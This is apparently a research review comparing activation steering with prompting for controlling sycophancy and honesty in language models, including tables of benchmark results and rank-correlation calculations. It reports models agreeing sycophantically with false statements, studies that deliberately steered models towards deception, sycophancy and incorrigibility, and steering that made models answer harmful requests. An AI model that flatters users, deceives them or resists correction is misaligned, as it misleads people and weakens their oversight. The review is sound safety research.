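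Changing the prompt worked better than adding the vector. When Buchan removed the casual framing and asked whether the model agreed, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Asking for an expert's honest assessment lowered it to 2%. With the neutral prompt alone, the model still agreed with every true statement, but adding the vector at half the earlier strength reduced this to 70%. The casual prompt caused the sycophancy in this experiment, so removing it was an unusually easy remedy. A developer can't rewrite what a real user says but could use a system prompt that warns the model against flattery, which Buchan did not test.

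Buchan's vector might have failed because it was applied too early in the model, at layer 8. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in early layers and separate only later. But steering at layer 16 also reduced agreement with true statements, and steering at layer 24 had hardly any effect. Another likely cause is that Buchan built the vector by contrasting all agreement with all disagreement. Buchan's study covers one main model and few topics. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

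Other reported reductions in sycophancy need the same check. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports lower sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, with the largest reductions where the starting rate was highest. A vector that made the model disagree more often in general could produce the same result.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which were not built to reduce sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors of this kind achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy from a purpose-built vector and preserved accuracy when the user was right.

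Reducing one form of sycophancy can also leave another in place. *Beacon* (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 45 two-choice questions and raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%. The published percentages imply that failures fell from about 15 to 11. Failures caused by emotional framing fell from about seven to two, but those from hedged sycophancy, where the model agrees more subtly, rose from about four to seven. With so few questions, this shift could be chance, but an overall accuracy score would not show it.

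### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Steering for a different purpose can make a model more sycophantic. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five activation steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards answering harmful requests, or away from hallucination or bias, and measured what happened to everything else across 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the datasets outside the target:

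entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

If four scores change by 10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7, because squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. A high value therefore means steering changed other behaviours, for better or worse.

Social behaviours (including sycophancy) and moral and political judgements changed the most. Average entanglement for the most affected category exceeded 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and was around 5% on the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. Steering a model to answer harmful requests consistently made it more sycophantic, perhaps because both behaviours involve going along with the user. Other effects were hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

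The scoring may explain part of the difference between the sycophancy and reasoning results. The reasoning tests are multiple-choice with an answer key, while GPT-4o rates free-text answers for sycophancy, and a change of style can affect its ratings.

Siu and colleagues tried applying the vector only to inputs that seemed to need it. For harmful requests, this kept the full effect and removed much of the entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary requests used to set the threshold. The study did not run the same tests on prompted or fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can also harm behaviours it does not target, so these results don't show that activation steering is the riskier choice.

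## Do results on checkable behaviours predict results on honesty and sycophancy?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence suggests that results on checkable behaviours poorly predict whether prompting or activation steering works better on broad traits. On one benchmark, difference-in-means matched prompting at making answers express a trait such as autonomy, but it almost never got the model to use a particular word. Rankings among steering vectors seem to carry over somewhat better, with clear exceptions.

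### What a direct test needs

A direct test would apply one set of methods to two kinds of target, for example writing in German and not giving in to a user who is wrong. The models and the amount of tuning would have to be the same for both. Each method would then have two ranks, and the rank correlation would show how well the order carries over:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

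The methods should include prompts and fine-tuned models as well as vectors, because a high correlation among vectors can't show how vectors compare with prompts. The sycophancy score also has to cover agreement with true statements, because Buchan's vector reduced that as well as sycophantic agreement.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares how nine published tests of persuasiveness rank fifteen language models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. The study ranks models instead of steering methods, but the statistics are the same. It cites advice to compare at least ten models. Even with fifteen, the correlation between two tests has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero.

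Smaller samples can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models' scores on two safety benchmarks for AI agents. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was 0.02 across 18 models.

Noise in an unreliable sycophancy test would also lower the correlation, even if the true order carried over perfectly. Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two tests by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities. They estimated each reliability by splitting the test's items in half and measuring how well the two halves agreed. For example, if a German test has a reliability of 0.95, a sycophancy test has a reliability of 0.60, and the observed correlation is 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.5 / √(0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.66. In the persuasion study, noise was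 unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Several steering studies contain parts of the test described above:

- *UniSteer* (2026) built all its activation steering methods from the same mixture of data. It then tested them on instructions with up to ten constraints, on three traits including sycophancy, and on 817 TruthfulQA questions. A program scored the constraints, and an answer passed only if it met every rule. This is close to the right design, but the models had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the purpose was to evaluate a new method.
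- *Steer Like the LLM* tested the same methods on format instructions and on traits such as sycophancy. Its abstract reports that its vectors compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on the traits, but makes no such claim for format. This hints that the order differs between the two.
- Yang and colleagues ran IFEval and TruthfulQA on 23 methods, but only to measure side effects while they steered the model towards unrelated concepts.

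A test with 23 methods could detect a correlation of about 0.42, but its estimate would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Many steering methods are also close variants, so 23 of them provide less information than 23 unrelated methods.

### From broad traits to single words

The most useful evidence so far comes from SteerEval, a benchmark introduced in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., March 2026). It covers language features, personality and sentiment, each at three levels. L1 is a broad intent, L2 is a way of expressing it, and L3 is a word or mark that the answer must contain. In personality, for example, one L1 target is autonomy, its L2 target is expressing autonomy through one's own choices, and its L3 target is the word "self-authored". L3 is therefore checkable, while L1 has no simple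 test.

Each combination of domain and level has eight concepts, with 30 test questions per concept. Xu and colleagues tested two prompts (one with three examples and one without), difference-in-means, PCA, and RePS, the trained vector that did well on AxBench. They chose the vectors' strengths using separate validation questions. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and the table averages these scores over the three domains.

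| Method | Gemma 2 9B, L1 | Gemma 2 9B, L3 | Qwen 2.5 7B, L1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, L3 | Llama 3.1 8B, L1 | Llama 3.1 8B, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.12 | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.79 | 1.01 | 2.87 | 1.00 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 0.09 | 2.69 | 0.14 | 2.68 | 0.16 |
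| PCA | 1.78 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| No steering | 1.19 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

On Gemma, difference-in-means matches prompting at L1. At L3, it does hardly better than no steering, while the prompts still score above 3. The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for the vectors at each level than its table does, including 2.76 for difference-in-means at L1, but the sharp drop by L3 is just as clear.

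The study used the judge model to score L3 too, although a program could have scored it exactly by searching for the required word. Judge errors can't plausibly explain a gap of three points on a four-point scale, but they could matter for closer comparisons, such as the one between the two prompts.

Adding the same vector throughout the answer is again the likely cause, because almost every sentence can express autonomy, but "self-authored" needs to appear only once. Prompts act more selectively. *Steer Like the LLM* found that they change a model's activations strongly at some tokens and almost not at all at others. RePS also adds one vector throughout, but it learns that vector from its effect on the output, and it reaches 1.92 on Gemma. So part of the failure comes from how difference-in-means computes its direction.

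### Why five methods cannot settle it

We can use SteerEval to work through the rank correlation that a direct test would report. These are the ranks on Gemma, where the two prompts tie for first place at L3:

| Method | L1 rank | L3 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePS | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt with examples | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Difference-in-means | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt without examples | 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
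| PCA | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 11.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 11.5) / 120, or about 0.4.

This correlation is very sensitive to small changes in the scores, because four of the five L1 scores are within 0.06 points of each other. If the prompt without examples had scored 0.07 points higher at L1, it would have come first instead of fourth, and the correlation would have been about 0.8.

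Five methods are also too few for any realistic result to be significant, because there are only 120 ways to order them. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* gives an example with five pairs in which even a correlation of 0.90 has a two-sided probability of 0.084 of arising by chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, significance at 5% requires a correlation of 1.0 with five methods, 0.738 with eight and 0.648 with ten.

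On Qwen and Llama, the same calculation gives a rank correlation of 0.9. This suggests that checkable traits can predict how methods rank on broad ones, but the correlation doesn't measure the gaps between methods. On Qwen, difference-in-means ranks fourth at both levels, yet it trails the prompt without examples by a negligible 0.05 points at L1 and by almost three points at L3. A developer who saw only the L3 results would conclude that the vector was useless, and the high rank correlation would seem to justify applying that conclusion to L1. A direct test should therefore report the gaps between methods as well as their order.

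SteerEval doesn't cover honesty or sycophancy. Its L1 targets are things a model will readily do when asked, such as sounding enthusiastic. By contrast, a model may be unable to identify its own flattery, and training may have taught it to disguise a false answer. The benchmark can show that success at one level of detail doesn't guarantee success at another, but how the methods would rank on honesty remains unknown.

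### Fifty behaviours, from double spacing to deception

Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours include sycophancy, deception and formatting. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with difference-in-means at layer 15 and compared steering with a prompt of the form "You are [persona description]". The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the target behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

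| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned traits, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style and format cues gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt. The paper gives no average for this category in its text, so we can't quantify the difference between its checkable and fuzzy behaviours.

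Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. For example, a model can sound anxious by changing only its manner, but it needs facts about Marie Curie's life to sound like her. If this is right, a test on formatting would be a poor predictor of results on personality, because the two depend on different things. Their conclusion would also fit the SteerEval results, where vectors did well on autonomy and badly on exact words.

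However, the steered answers were often poor. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and their coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. A score of 90.8 for a personality trait is much less impressive if the answer doesn't address the question. If the study had combined the trait score with relevance, as most of the benchmarks do, steering's small leads on personality and misaligned traits might well have disappeared.

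The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the search over steering strengths, character types and style cues peaked higher than personality and misaligned traits, but in the final comparison personality scored well above character types. A caption names the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the prompted model, while the methods section names Llama 3.1 8B. The paper lists fine-tuning among its methods but reports no results for it. The study also steered at only one layer, and format may need a different one.

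### Inducing a bad trait is not suppressing it

For honesty and sycophancy, the direction of the change matters even more than these flaws. Bas and Novak made a model more deceptive and sycophantic, but developers want to make models less so.

As with harmful requests, safety training may make a model resist a prompt to deceive people, and a vector can bypass some of that resistance. Steering's lead of about two points on misaligned traits could therefore reflect this resistance to the prompt, and could vanish when the aim is to make a model more honest. Herbster and colleagues' truthful system prompt did score higher than their vectors, though on an easier task.

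Refusals can distort rankings in other ways too. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as a failed attempt to persuade, and found that models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data. If these include cases where the prompted model declined to play a manipulator, the prompt's score covers only the cases where the model complied, which makes prompting look better. Either rule is defensible, but using one for format and the other for sycophancy would change the ranking even if the methods stayed the same.

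It isn't clear whether inducing a trait is easier than suppressing it. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports strong effects when steering towards incorrigibility and smaller ones towards corrigibility, because the models were already highly corrigible. Luo and colleagues write that suppressing undesirable behaviours is often straightforward, while amplifying them is harder in models trained to follow instructions. These findings may differ because the models behaved differently before steering, since a model that often gives in to users has more room to improve than one that already behaves well. Results for inducing a trait are therefore weak evidence about suppressing it, even when the method, model and trait are the same.

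### Does the order of the vectors carry over?

We have more reason to expect results to transfer when we compare steering vectors only with each other, because they share a mechanism. A method that finds cleaner directions, or does less damage when steering the model, should have an advantage on any behaviour.

SteerEval gives this argument some support. RePS beats difference-in-means, which beats PCA, on all three models at both L1 and L3, although RePS leads by only 0.02 points on Gemma at L1. However, the gap between vectors and prompts does not carry over.

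Further support comes from Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, who compared eight activation steering methods on two safety targets. The first was toxicity, which a trained classifier scored on continuations of 1,000 prompts. The second was TruthfulQA, where two judge models rated whether answers were true and informative. The paper doesn't calculate rank correlations between the two, but its tables contain the scores needed to do so:

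| Model | All eight methods | Without A-LQR, the paper's main new method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.54 |

All the correlations are positive, but none of the first three reaches the 0.738 needed for significance with eight methods. A-LQR comes first on both targets on every model, which explains much of the agreement. Its developers may have put more effort into tuning it than the other methods. The TruthfulQA scores of two other methods are identical on Gemma and Llama, including the margins of error, which suggests a copying error. TruthfulQA also measures accuracy more than honesty.

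An older study, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite pattern when it tested two kinds of vector on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Function vectors come from the few attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contribute most to a task. In-context vectors come from activation differences across the whole model. Function vectors did better on all four exact tasks, such as naming a country's capital or capitalising a word, but in-context vectors did better on both broad tasks, which were making text less toxic and making it more positive. When the goal was more positive text, function vectors made it less positive.

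Part of this reversal may be due to tuning. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but, in the main comparison, added the function vectors at one fixed layer. When they moved the function vectors to later middle layers, performance improved by 10% to 21% on the broad tasks but fell on the exact tasks. Someone choosing by results on the exact tasks would therefore have picked the wrong method and the wrong layer for the broad ones.

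The ranking of methods can also differ between safety targets. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on its target by its entanglement, so a high ratio means a strong effect with few side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, a different method had the best ratio for each of the three targets: answering harmful requests, reducing hallucination and reducing bias. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between harmful requests and hallucination works out at 0.1 on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither figure is precise with so few methods, but if the order changes this much between two safety targets on Llama, no checkable behaviour can predict both of them well on that model.

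### Whether the mechanism is really shared

The argument from a shared mechanism also holds only if the model represents checkable and fuzzy behaviours in similar ways. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a single linear measure of the activations had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked, across 24 standardised families of concepts. This suggests that the same property makes many concepts steerable. But the measure predicts which concepts a vector can control, and a direct test would have to predict which method controls them best.

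Other studies find less regularity. Bas and Novak measured the distance between activations with and without each behaviour and found almost no correlation with steering success (−0.045). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested several measures, including intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Higher intrinsic dimension went with better steering on truthfulness and safety data but worse steering on persona data. The other measures' relationship with steering did not reverse in this way, and the paper suggests that intrinsic dimension was mostly tracking differences between layers.

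Braun and colleagues found that steering success depends mainly on the behaviour. Braun describes predicting that success from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration, so nobody can yet predict whether German and sycophancy will respond to the same methods.

Sycophancy may also lie in a different part of the model than language does. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes earlier work in which classifiers could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering worked only in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* also uses classifiers to look for the best place to intervene. Most language vectors act on the residual stream. If sycophancy has to be steered elsewhere, the best method for steering language could fail on it, and no language test would reveal the problem.

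### One label, several behaviours

Even if results on a German test correlated perfectly with results on one sycophancy test, they might not predict sycophancy in general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. It found that benchmarks with the same capability label, such as two tests of mathematics, ranked the models similarly, but those with the same safety label often did not.

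Steering research also groups different behaviours under one label. Praise and sycophantic agreement are both called sycophancy, but Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer them separately, and they warn against drawing conclusions about sycophancy as a whole from a single score. A vector's name can also be misleading. Buchan found that the model distinguished sycophantic from factual agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both.

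It would therefore make sense to measure how well different sycophancy tests agree on how to rank steering methods before asking whether results on German predict that ranking. If two sycophancy tests disagree, a low correlation with German could simply mean that the researchers chose the wrong test.

### Checkable tasks as a minimum bar

Results on checkable behaviours may not predict how well a method will control honesty, but they could still rule out methods that have no chance of doing so. If a vector can't get a model to include the word "hooray", it seems unlikely to make the model honest.

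SteerEval shows why this is unsafe. Suppose a team tested every method on L3 first and kept only those that scored at least 2 out of 4. On Gemma, the team would reject difference-in-means, which scored 0.09, and RePS, which narrowly missed with 1.92. Yet difference-in-means was as good as any other method at the broader task, personality at L1. It scored 3.10 there, the same as the prompt with examples and slightly above the prompt without them. The judge also rated the trait as more clearly present in the steered answers, at 3.16, compared with 2.71 and 2.57 for the two prompts.

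The result also depends on which checkable task is used to screen methods. *CLaS-Bench* and SteerEval both tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On output language in *CLaS-Bench*, difference-in-means clearly beat both prompts, so a passing score set between their results would have kept the vector and ruled out prompting. On required words in SteerEval, a passing score set the same way would have kept prompting and ruled out the vector. For broad traits on that model, the vector scored 2.68 and the prompts 2.85 and 3.33, so neither method should have been ruled out.

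Requiring a minimum score on a checkable task is easier to defend when the task is part of the goal. A company that needs honest answers in German can reject a method that doesn't produce German, and anyone who needs honest answers can reject a method that produces unreadable ones. But honesty doesn't require a model to use a particular word on command, so failing that task is no reason to reject a method for making models honest.
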